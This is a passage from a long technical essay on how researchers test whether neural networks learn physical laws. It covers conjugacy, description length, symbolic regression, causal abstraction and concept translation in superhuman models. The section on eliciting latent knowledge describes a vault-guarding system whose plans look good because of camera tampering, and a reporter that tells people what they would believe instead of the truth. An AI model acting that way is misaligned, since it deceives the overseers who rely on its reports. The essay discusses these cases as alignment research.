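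The network's wrong answers help show whether it uses one law or separate rules, since correct answers agree whatever produced them. Suppose the network uses one law but overestimates the star's mass by 2%. It will then move the planet along a circular orbit about 1% too fast on either route, so the two errors will match. If it used separate rules, there would be no reason to expect the errors to match.

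Agreement of this kind does not show that the law is correct. A network that consistently applied a force proportional to 1/r³ would also pass, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

### Reused variables and consistent edits

A network that has learned a single law should also use the same internal variables for different tasks. For a spring, the next position, the time of the next turning point and the energy all depend on position, momentum and stiffness. The network may encode these three quantities in different variables, but three numbers are enough for every task. A researcher can add tasks one at a time and count how many internal variables affect the outputs. The count should level off at three if the network uses one law, but keep rising if it uses separate rules for each task.

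The count has to include only variables that the network uses, which a researcher can check by changing a variable and watching the outputs.

Such edits can themselves test whether a network uses one law or many separate rules. If one internal variable holds the stiffness, then changing it from 4 to 16 should halve the predicted period for both wide and narrow swings, and change the predicted energy to match. If the edit affects only wide swings, the network probably has a separate rule for narrow ones. A researcher can run this test without knowing what a variable represents, by copying its value from one run into another and checking whether all the new predictions fit a single spring.

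A failed edit is less informative, because it may have missed a second copy of the variable or left a related one, such as x², unchanged.

### New combinations of familiar conditions

Separate rules should also fail on new combinations of familiar conditions. One could train a network on soft springs with strong friction and stiff springs with weak friction, then test it on stiff springs with strong friction. A network with one law can combine the stiffness and friction from its training examples, but a network with a separate rule for each type of spring has no rule for this type. It might still do fairly well by blending the rules it has.

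Average scores can hide such failures. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) examines large networks trained to forecast many kinds of physical systems. It finds that they generalise under some conditions and over some time scales but not others, depending on their training data, size and design. It criticises evaluations that combine all conditions into one number.

A network that has learned a single law can still fail under new conditions that the law does not cover, so such a failure does not show that the network has separate rules. The Keplerian transformer, for example, could have an exact law for one planet orbiting a star and still fail on a system with a third body. A fair test therefore uses new combinations of conditions that the proposed law covers.

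### Counting the bits

The difference between one law and many rules can be measured by description length, which is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state a theory plus the number needed to record its errors. This total can be large because the theory follows every detail of the data and so takes many bits to state, or because it is crude and leaves large errors to record.

Springs with a mass of 1 and different stiffnesses, observed at a fixed time step, can be described by separate rules or by a single law. A separate rule for each spring could be a table of four numbers that advances its position and momentum. At 32 bits per number, each table takes 128 bits, so 100 springs take 12,800 bits. A single law requires a formula that calculates the table from the stiffness. The formula's length is fixed, and each spring adds only 32 bits for its stiffness, or 3,200 bits for 100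 springs.

The total description length depends on the language used to write the theory, so an unfamiliar encoding may look long. But the translation into familiar variables has a fixed length and is needed only once. A 1,000-bit translation adds 1,000 bits whether the theory covers one spring or a million. How quickly the description grows as contexts are added is therefore a better test than its length in any one context. In practice, researchers can't find the shortest possible description of a network, so they can only calculate upper limits. A long description may mean that they missed a shorter one.

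### The AI Physicist

Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, used description length to turn local theories into more general ones. Their program, the AI Physicist, learned from the motion of a ball moving through a plane divided into regions with different forces. Each theory consisted of a function that predicts the ball's next position from its previous two, and a classifier that marks where that function applies.

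Training minimised the harmonic mean of the theories' errors at each point so that the theories would specialise. If two theories have errors of 1 and 0.01, the harmonic mean is 2/(1/1 + 1/0.01), or about 0.020. Halving the larger error barely changes the mean, but halving the smaller one reduces it to about 0.010. Training therefore improves whichever theory already works best at that point.

The program then simplified each theory. It counted log₂[(1 + |m|)n] bits for a fraction m/n, so 3/2 costs 3 bits, while a decimal such as 1.4999917 costs about 33 at the program's usual precision. In one region, replacing −0.99999994 with −1 and similar numbers with whole ones reduced the theory from 212.7 to 55.6 bits, and its errors took slightly fewer bits too. The result was

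next x = 2 × current x − previous x + 0.010882,

with a similar equation for y. This is motion under a constant force.

Finally, the program grouped theories of similar length, compared their formulas and replaced the numbers that varied with parameters. It merged theories of constant force from different regions into one theory with an adjustable constant in each direction, which Wu and Tegmark call a "gravity" theory.

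Across 40 simulated worlds, the median theory took 199 bits, compared with 11,339 for an ordinary network. The program solved 92.5% of the worlds. Solving a world meant finding every whole number and fraction exactly and other numbers to within 0.0001. These results exclude points near the boundaries between regions. The program did not exactly solve any of the harder worlds, in which a charged double pendulum moved between two electric fields.

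The merging step relied on similar laws having similar formulas, which they did because all the theories used the same x and y coordinates. If one theory had described a spring by x and another by φ, the program would have had no basis for merging them. For unfamiliar encodings, a researcher would first have to look for a change of variables between the theories, using the methods of the previous section.

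How many laws remain also depends on what counts as a parameter. The position-only rule for a frictionless spring, from an earlier section, gives the next position by multiplying the current position by a factor c and subtracting the previous position. With an adjustable constant added, the same formula also covers a constant force, for which c = 2. Newton's second law covers still more cases because it allows any force at any position. But a freely chosen force can fit any number of separate rules, so merging them is worthwhile only if the force itself has a short description.

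### One law in several charts

A correct law may need more than one set of coordinates. Mathematicians call each set, together with the region it covers, a chart. For example, if a pendulum can swing over the top, its angle θ, measured from the bottom, jumps from π to −π as it passes the top. A second angle, θ′, measured from the top, has no jump there but has one at the bottom, so at least one of the two angles varies smoothly at every position.

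With k for the acceleration due to gravity divided by the length, the law is

θ̈ = −k sin θ in the first chart and θ̈′ = k sin θ′ in the second.

When each angle is near zero, gravity pulls θ towards zero but pushes θ′ away from it. A researcher who found both formulas in a network might conclude that the network had learned one rule for hanging pendulums and an opposite rule for upright ones.

A transition map connects the two formulas by translating one chart into the other wherever both apply. On the right-hand side of the swing, θ′ = θ − π, and substituting this into the second formula gives exactly the first because sin(θ − π) = −sin θ. On the left-hand side, θ′ = θ + π gives the same result. If there are three charts, translating from the first to the second and then to the third must give the same result as translating directly from the first to the third.

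Separate rules usually fail this test. Suppose a network uses θ̈ = −kθ near the bottom and θ̈′ = kθ′ near the top, which are good approximations for small angles. At 90° from the bottom, both rules give an acceleration of −1.57k, so a network that switched between them there would show no jump. But at 120° the first rule gives −2.09k and the second −1.05k, while the true value is −0.87k. A researcher should therefore compare the rules across the whole overlap, not only at the point where the network switches.

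No one supplies the transition map for a trained network, so a researcher has to learn it from some of the trajectories that cross the overlap and test it on others, as with any learned change of variables.

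## Should a test for learning a law require a form that people recognise?

Physicists usually write a law as a short formula, and some researchers credit a network with learning a law only if they can recover such a formula from it. Others accept any form that a permitted change of variables turns into the known law. A third group ignores the network's internal form and judges only its predictions.

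### The case for requiring a formula

*Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model has learned to "understand" the physics if researchers can recover a compact mathematical form of a law from it. A short formula cannot contain a long list of special cases, and anyone can test it under conditions that were not in the network's data.

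The best-known evidence for this approach comes from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They simulated groups of four or eight particles with various forces between them, such as springs, gravity and electric charge. A graph network, which treats the particles as points joined by lines, predicted each particle's acceleration in three steps:

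1. One small network takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The program adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle.
3. Another small network, N, turns this total and the particle's own properties into an acceleration.

Newton's mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and their total determines its acceleration. The training data contained no forces, but the messages could still become linear mixtures of the force components. To see why, ignore the masses and suppose that N is right for any number of neighbours. If two neighbours exert forces f₁ and f₂ and send messages e₁ and e₂, then

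N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂).

N must therefore be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as a force, N also has an inverse, so each message is a linear function of the force.

Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the messages. For springs in two dimensions, one message component was

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles and r is their distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), a mixture of the two components of the true spring force.

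The result depended on how the researchers restricted the messages. The table compares four versions of the network. The middle columns cover springs in two dimensions, and the last column covers four force laws in two and three dimensions.

| Messages | R² with true force | Prediction error | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components, no restriction | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0 of 8 |
| As many components as dimensions | 1.000 | 0.046 | 8 of 8 |
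| 100 components, penalty on their size | 1.000 | 0.045 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 noisy components, penalty on information | 0.883 | 1.7 | 4 of 8 |

Researchers never recovered a formula from the unrestricted network, although it predicted the springs' behaviour about as well as the best network did. They did recover the spring formula from the noisy network, although its error was 36 times as large. So whether researchers can recover a formula from a network doesn't reliably show how well it predicts.

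The unrestricted network may even have contained the force. Suppose that each message has two components, F + 5s and s, where F is the force and s is some irrelevant quantity. If N subtracts five times the second total from the first, the s terms cancel and the prediction is exact. But if F and s are independent and vary equally, a fit of the first component to the force has an R² of only 0.04. By the algebra above, a researcher could recover the force by passing a single message through N. (This might work poorly in practice, because N only ever received totals of several messages during training.)

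### Formulas that outperform their networks

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known formula. They used a simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter to predict how much denser than average the universe is around a clump. The extracted formula had an error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

A further test excluded the densest regions from the training data. The network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the densest regions. The formula's errors were 0.081 and 0.089, so it fitted the training data less well but generalised better.

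This result is good for astronomers, but it weakens the formula as evidence about the network. If the network had computed the formula, the two would have had the same error on the densest regions. The search's preference for simple expressions may have given the formula a regularity that the network had learned only roughly.

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) extended the method by training a graph network on 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons, and recovered a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

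In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) gradually pruned the messages during training, so they did not need to know the number of dimensions in advance. They recovered all four force laws they tested. They also trained a network on a single trajectory of the Lorenz system, after converting its three variables into many measurements. The network predicted that trajectory better than the formulas extracted from the network did, but the formulas had a much lower error over 200 new trajectories. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecewise rules. If so, researchers can extract a useful law from a network that does not follow one.

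### Assumptions hidden in the search

A formula search can also have part of its answer built in. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that searched motion-tracking data for physical laws. They reported that it found Hamiltonians and Lagrangians "without any prior knowledge about physics". The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) repeats this description and credits them with starting a new field.

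Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute the claim. The program compares the observed ratio dx/dy of two variables' rates of change with a ratio that it calculates from a candidate formula f. For systems with more than two variables, the published rule calculates

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx).

The top of this fraction is dx/dy times the bottom, whatever f is. Every formula would therefore get a perfect score, and the program could not have chosen between them.

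Hillar and Sommer infer that the program really used a different rule. For a position x and velocity v, it favours formulas that satisfy one of two equations:

v̇ ∂f/∂v + v ∂f/∂x = 0 or v̇ ∂f/∂v − v ∂f/∂x = 0.

For the spring in the first section, v̇ = −4x. The energy ½v² + 2x² satisfies the equation with the plus sign, and the Lagrangian ½v² − 2x² satisfies the one with the minus sign. The choice of sign determines whether the program finds the energy or the Lagrangian.

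The objection is stronger for the minus version. With one position and one velocity, the plus version requires only that f stay constant, which assumes little physics. The minus version amounts to Newton's second law if f is ½mv² minus a potential energy. A double pendulum's kinetic energy doesn't have the form ½mv², which may explain why the program never found its Lagrangian.

The inferred rule can't be the whole explanation, however, because the program found the double pendulum's energy, which doesn't satisfy either equation for any single pair of its angles and angular velocities. Even so, the square of the energy fits the plus version as well as the energy itself does, so only a preference for short formulas would favour the familiar form.

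### Short in which variables?

The length of a formula depends on the variables it uses. The textbook equations of the Lorenz system have seven terms. After a general linear mixing of the three variables, each of the three equations can have three linear and six quadratic terms, for a total of 27. Tan and colleagues' formulas differed from the textbook ones partly because nothing in the training fixed how the variables were mixed. They recognised the system by converting its trajectories back, which gave the familiar two-lobed shape.

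Length also depends on which functions the search may use. An earlier section described an exact rule for the pendulum, v̇ = Sₓₓx, whose function S has no formula in elementary functions. Mathematicians have a name, Si, for the function whose slope is (sin x)/x and whose value at zero is zero. With Si on the list of permitted functions, one solution is just

S = −x Si(x) − cos x.

A network that held S would pass or fail the formula requirement depending on whether someone had included Si.

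Wetzel and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained a network to decide whether two observations of a planet's position and velocity came from the same orbit. The network had to compress each observation into one number before comparing them. It was right about 97% of the time on new data. The number it computed was about −403 times the angular momentum, x·vy − y·vx.

When the researchers gave every orbit the same angular momentum, a new network reached about 99% accuracy. They could not find a formula for its number, although the number's square closely followed the energy. Their search used only polynomials, and the energy contains a term proportional to 1/r, which is not a polynomial in x and y. Because they found no formula, the more accurate network would not count as having understood the physics by their own standard.

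### Allowing a change of variables

The tests for conjugacy use a more lenient standard, which requires only that one of the allowed transformations turn the network's rule into the known law. This standard accepts unfamiliar encodings but still lets a researcher make a precise claim, such as that a network has learned the law "up to a linear change of variables".

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop the idea for computation in general. They hold that a system implements an algorithm, relative to a stated class of translations, if some translation in the class meets two conditions. It must convert the system's variables into ones that can be grouped to match the algorithm's. Changing a variable in the system and then translating must also give the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in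 the algorithm.

They illustrate this with a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as when the objects in each pair match. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the activations. A researcher who looked only at individual neurons would have missed that match.

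### Judging behaviour alone

A test that ignores the network's interior doesn't require choosing a class of translations. Under this test, a network has learned the spring's law if it can predict the period and what happens when someone pushes the mass or changes the stiffness. The test favours no notation, measures what an engineer most needs to know, and works on systems whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

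Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly, but they think it is unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game.

The objection is weaker for continuous systems with many conditions. A table for springs with 1,000 values each of position, momentum and stiffness needs a billion entries, and each new kind of push multiplies that number. Success on many unplanned interventions is therefore good evidence that the network isn't using a table. But any finite set of tests leaves some conditions untried, and looking inside the network can help predict how it will behave in those conditions.

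### When the decoder does the work

A test that is too lenient about form can be meaningless, because the decoder used to read the network may supply the law itself. Suppose a network only copies a spring's starting position and momentum, 1 and 0. A decoder that simulates a spring of stiffness 4 correctly gives a position of −0.416 after one unit of time, while a decoder that simulates a stiffness of 9 would give −0.990. If the test allows any decoder, the copied numbers count as encoding both laws. By the same standard, a list of planets' starting positions and velocities would encode Newton's law of gravitation, or a false law in which force falls as 1/r³.

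Philosophers have long known about this problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar "triviality arguments" against early theories of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. A common response was to require that the system's causes and effects also match those of the computation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this requirement is not enough when the translation may be arbitrarily complex. The paper studies a test that applies an invertible map to a network's activations, replaces the part that supposedly holds one variable with the same part from another input, and reverses the map. The network then finishes its calculation, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

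Under their theorem, if a network solves a task, any algorithm for that task will pass. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to produce the required output. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of numbers stored on a computer.

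The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, even on sentences that the researchers had not used to train the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

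In practice, the flexible maps did not match every algorithm. On the task with pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm stored the first object, and its score stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were still too limited for this case.

### How to restrict the decoder

The most direct remedy is to limit the decoder's complexity. Li and colleagues require the decoder to belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones. This prevents it from simulating a planet's orbit but not a spring, whose position after one unit of time is a linear function, −0.416x + 0.455p. The limit can also reject a correct law, since no linear decoder can recover x from the spring's r and φ.

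Li and colleagues therefore also require that a decoder of the same kind not work equally well on the raw input. This rules out a network that only copies the starting state, because the decoder would give the same answers without the network. They point out that a series of measurements of one quantity often already contains a system's full state, so finding that state in a network may show only that the network kept its input.

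Sutter and colleagues tracked a language model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. Their most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training, and even before it, when the model's weights were random. Simpler maps worked only later in training. A complex map that works is therefore little evidence by itself that a network has learned the task, but the simplest map that works can show what training has changed. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complex a map may be.

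Fixing the decoder before the test prevents a researcher from choosing between stiffnesses of 4 and 9 after seeing the answer, but the researcher could still choose a decoder that is itself a correct simulator. Testing the decoder on new examples of the same kind isn't enough either, since the maps for random networks passed such tests.

Requiring one decoder for all contexts rules out a patchwork of decoders that each work only for certain springs. But a general simulator that is also given the stiffness would still pass. The requirement can also be too strict, because a correct law may need different coordinates in different regions. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models that apply only in some contexts, and speculate that general-purpose systems may contain nothing broader.

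The remaining requirement is that the network itself use what the decoder finds. If a decoder calculates the force from a copied starting state, that force plays no part in the network's output. Geiger and colleagues give a subtler example with two circuits for the task of comparing pairs:

- One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results.
- The other checks the first pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four objects.

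An invertible translation turns one circuit into the other, because comparing the final answer with the first pair's result gives the second pair's result. But overwriting the first pair's result changes the final answer only in the circuit that checks the pairs separately. To change the answer in the other circuit, a researcher would also have to rewrite the rule for the final answer. Geiger and colleagues question whether such complicated changes should count.

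They also discuss the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a decoder reads a stiffness of 5 from a network that is predicting the period of a spring with stiffness 4. If the network uses that value, it should predict a period of 2.81 instead of 3.14. A decoder that computed the stiffness from the raw data would always give 4, so its output could not explain the error.

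None of these restrictions is enough alone. Sutter and colleagues show that evidence that a network uses some information means little if the map used to interpret the network is unrestricted. A simple decoder can also find information that the network ignores. A convincing test would fix a simple decoder in advance, show that it fails on raw inputs and random networks, and use it to change the network's predictions under new conditions.

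### Two aims behind the dispute

Part of the disagreement comes from combining the aim of finding out what a network has learned with the aim of giving people a law they can use. The published version of Cranmer and colleagues' paper emphasises the second aim when it describes the method as a way to understand systems "in an explicit algebraic language".

A readable formula is a reasonable requirement for the second aim. People need to check a law, teach it and combine it with others, and they may accept some loss of accuracy to make this easier. Tan and colleagues note that adding drag or relativistic effects to Newton's second law would make it harder to interpret for little gain in accuracy. Such a formula should be judged by how well it describes the world, whether or not the network follows it.

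To find out what the network has learned, a researcher should instead compare the formula with the network, including where the network is wrong. The dark matter formula was more accurate than the network on the densest regions, which made it successful as a law for astronomers but also meant that it failed to describe the network there. By contrast, the network that compared orbits with equal angular momentum gave physicists no formula, but its close link with the energy suggests that it had learned something physical.

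## Can physics help us translate the concepts of models that surpass experts?

When a network encodes the spring's law in unfamiliar variables, physicists can compare the encoding with the law they already know. When a model predicts better than any expert, they may have no known law to compare it with. This case worries researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would want to question such a model using their own concepts, but the model may not use those concepts to describe the world.

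### Reporting the facts or reporting what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to account for the tampering, so its calculations must contain some information about the tampering even though the footage does not.

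The researchers would therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can only train it on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A direct translator converts the model's variables into people's. If the model records what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
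- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever the person is right. When tampering fools the person, only the direct translator gives the true answer. If the training answers include human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

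A spring with a faulty sensor is a simple example of the problem. The mass from the first section, released at x = 1, reaches −1 after half a cycle. Suppose a low battery makes the position sensor read 0.5 too high, so it shows −0.5. A network that receives the battery voltage can learn to predict this reading. A direct translator would report a position of −1. A human simulator would report −0.5, because that is what a person who trusts the sensor would say. If every training question came from a sensor with a good battery, both reporters would answer them all correctly.

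One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the model's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary with the state without translating it.

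### Goals stated in an outdated description

A related problem arises when a system changes its description of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new description may not contain atoms as distinct objects, leaving the goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a description.

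De Blanc's solution is to find a translation φ from new states to old ones. If the goal is a function U that gives each old state a score, then a new state s gets the score U(φ(s)). The method searches for φ together with a rough inverse. Translating a new state, advancing it under the old description and translating back should give nearly the same result as advancing it under the new description. The same should hold when starting from an old state and swapping the two descriptions. This requirement is a probabilistic relative of conjugacy. The two descriptions should also predict the same observations.

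In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns the corridor has five. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the two ends correctly. It matched the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and split the new middle square almost evenly between those two. The goal therefore carries over cleanly, because the right-hand end scores 1 and every other square scores 0. A goal of standing on the old second square would not carry over cleanly, because the new second square would score 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

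The method works only for descriptions with a finite number of states, and de Blanc says that it is impractical for large ones.

### Why physics is a useful trial ground

No one can check a reporter's answers about tampering that people can't detect. With a simulated spring, researchers can check every answer, because the simulator records the true position whatever the sensor shows. They can also write down the correct translation, because they design the encoding of the variables and can reverse it. And they can generate as much data as they need, including examples of rare faults.

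*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) studies networks that generate video, using videos already classed as physically plausible or implausible. It runs the generator backwards to recover the internal states for each video, then trains linear probes to predict plausibility from those states. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a blog post that predates the report by Christiano and colleagues, looks for an honest translator in a toy world, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Its author describes the attempt as incomplete.

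### A trial with a disguised law

A fuller trial would need two teams, designers and translators, and could run as follows:

1. The designers choose a known law and an invertible change of variables, and train a network on data in the new variables.
2. The translators receive the network. They may run it on any input and inspect or alter its activations, but they don't know the law or the disguise.
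3. The translators submit a set of quantities, a way to calculate them from the activations, and a law for how they change.
4. The designers describe new experiments in ordinary physical terms, and the translators predict the results.

Suppose the designers use the spring from the first section, with ẋ = p and ṗ = −4x, but give the network only u = x + p² and v = p. In these variables the law is

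u̇ = v − 8uv + 8v³ and v̇ = −4u + 4v².

The translators have to discover that u − v² behaves as a position and v as its momentum. The designers then announce that a constant force of 4 will push the mass. With the right translation, ṗ becomes −4x + 4, so the mass oscillates around x = 1 with its usual period of π.

Someone who mistakes u for the position might simply add 4 to the equation for v̇. This gives the correct resting point, u = 1 and v = 0. But for a small displacement d from it, the equations become approximately ḋ = −7v and v̇ = −4d, so d̈ = 28d. They predict that the mass will move away from the resting point instead of oscillating around it. The error appears only in the new experiment, because the equations without the force fit the undisturbed motion perfectly.

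The push also shows which variable is position and which is momentum, which undisturbed motion can't settle. As the section on testing for sameness explained, the spring's law looks the same if p/2 is treated as position and −2x as momentum. Translators who chose those labels would wrongly expect the mass to rest at u = 4 and v = 2. Nothing in a network trained on undisturbed springs could correct them, so they should see a few runs with a push before the scoring starts. The scored experiments should then use other changes, such as a stiffer spring or added friction.

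The trial would also need several controls:

- Some of the networks should contain separate rules and others should be untrained, to check that the translators don't find a law in every network.
- Another group should receive the training data without the network. If it does as well as the translators, the network added nothing.
- Some of the laws should differ from the textbook ones, for example with a force of −4x³, so that no one can succeed by guessing a familiar law.

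A harder version could include the faulty sensor. The translators would get the true position only for sensors with good batteries, then have to report it for sensors with low batteries, which a human simulator would fail to do.

No published study seems to have tried this whole design, although several contain parts of it. Morishita and Todo hid the Ising model's order parameter behind random signs and recovered the signs from a network's weights, but they had designed the encoding themselves. *LAWFUL* examines a transformer trained on motion-capture and radar data that include neither the speed nor the frequency shift in the Doppler relation, but the researcher has to supply that relation.

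Three benchmarks for language models come close to testing this kind of translation, but they ask the model to investigate a simulated environment, not to translate the internal variables of another network. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the model chooses its own experiments to investigate a simulated world with a hidden force law. Its scores depend on its predictions for new trajectories and on how well its explanation matches a human-written description. *SciGame* (2026) includes altered versions of real scientific relations to test whether a model follows the evidence or its memory. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms that each change one law of ordinary physics.

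### When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

Translation would be easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concept must be a function of another's. They assume that both learners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

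- Mediation: for anyone who knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines its value, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any two well-separated portions of the gas give nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the detailed motion of those in the other.

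Suppose that the first learner uses a natural variable and the second uses any variable that satisfies mediation. The second learner's variable must then carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. By redundancy, both parts contain the natural variable's value, so the second learner's variable must determine it. Conversely, the second learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its variable, so a concept that is guaranteed to be translatable must be a function of each part alone.

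The result is robust to small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Someone who sees the second batch can predict which side came up more often in the first with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, a learner who knows the exact bias can work out the more frequent side with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

This result guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell note that the learners still have to find it. It also does not determine which variables the learners use. For a frictionless spring, the states at two moments determine each other, so the whole state is natural. Any invertible relabelling of the state is also natural, including a = x + p and b = x − p.

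The redundancy condition is also a problem in the vault example. If X₁ is the camera's image, the condition requires the image to determine where the diamond is, which it doesn't do after tampering. If tampering is rare, the condition still holds approximately, but the guarantee then limits only the average uncertainty and can fail when tampering occurs.

### Do trained models converge in practice?

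*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they become more similar in which items they place close together and which they place far apart.

Later studies disagree about what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limits the convergence to local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are each other's nearest neighbours, according to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*. It relies on a statistical correction that largely removes the growth in a more global measure of similarity. Shi and colleagues show that the way the correction treats a network's layers can remove this growth by itself, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges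 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge beyond local neighbourhoods, but exact distances agree much less.

Models of matter are a better test for physics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Models that are given molecules as text had representations somewhat similar to those of models that are given the positions of atoms in space. As materials models got better at predicting energy, their representations became more like those of the best model.

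However, on structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models predicted poorly and had similar representations that lacked important information. Similarity between models' representations is therefore not in itself evidence that the models have learned the right concepts.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They took four models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and tried to reconstruct each model's internal features from another's. On a scale where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means roughly none, a single linear map for all the data gave an average error of 0.66, which leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. Using a separate linear map for each small neighbourhood reduced the error to 0.37, leaving about 14% unexplained. They point out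 that learning to predict energy only weakly constrains a model's other features.

The two results are compatible because Edamadaka and colleagues mainly measured whether two models place the same structures near each other. Two models can do this even if no single linear map turns one model's features into the other's.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) shows what this difference means for translation. The researchers applied 36 models to observations of the same galaxies from different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, at least one stage of the network showed more agreement about neighbours than expected by chance. They also trained linear probes to read a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, from representations of one survey's images. For one pair of surveys, the probes had an average R² of 0.503 on the survey they were trained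 on. On the other survey, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43, which is much worse than guessing the average redshift.

Turning a map by 90° has a similar effect. Every town keeps the same neighbours, but a rule that reads latitude from the vertical axis no longer works. Duraphe and colleagues' result shows that translation can still be necessary when neighbourhoods are shared. It doesn't show that translation is impossible, because they deliberately allowed no adjustment between surveys.

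### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpasses human experts at the game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. The overlap may be only partial in strong networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

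Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some inferior lines, and searched for a v with few nonzero entries that satisfied

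v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ is those along an inferior one. (For concepts that a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.)

They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked a concept could learn it from example positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remaining candidates because directions found in AlphaZero's games described them no better than directions found in human games.

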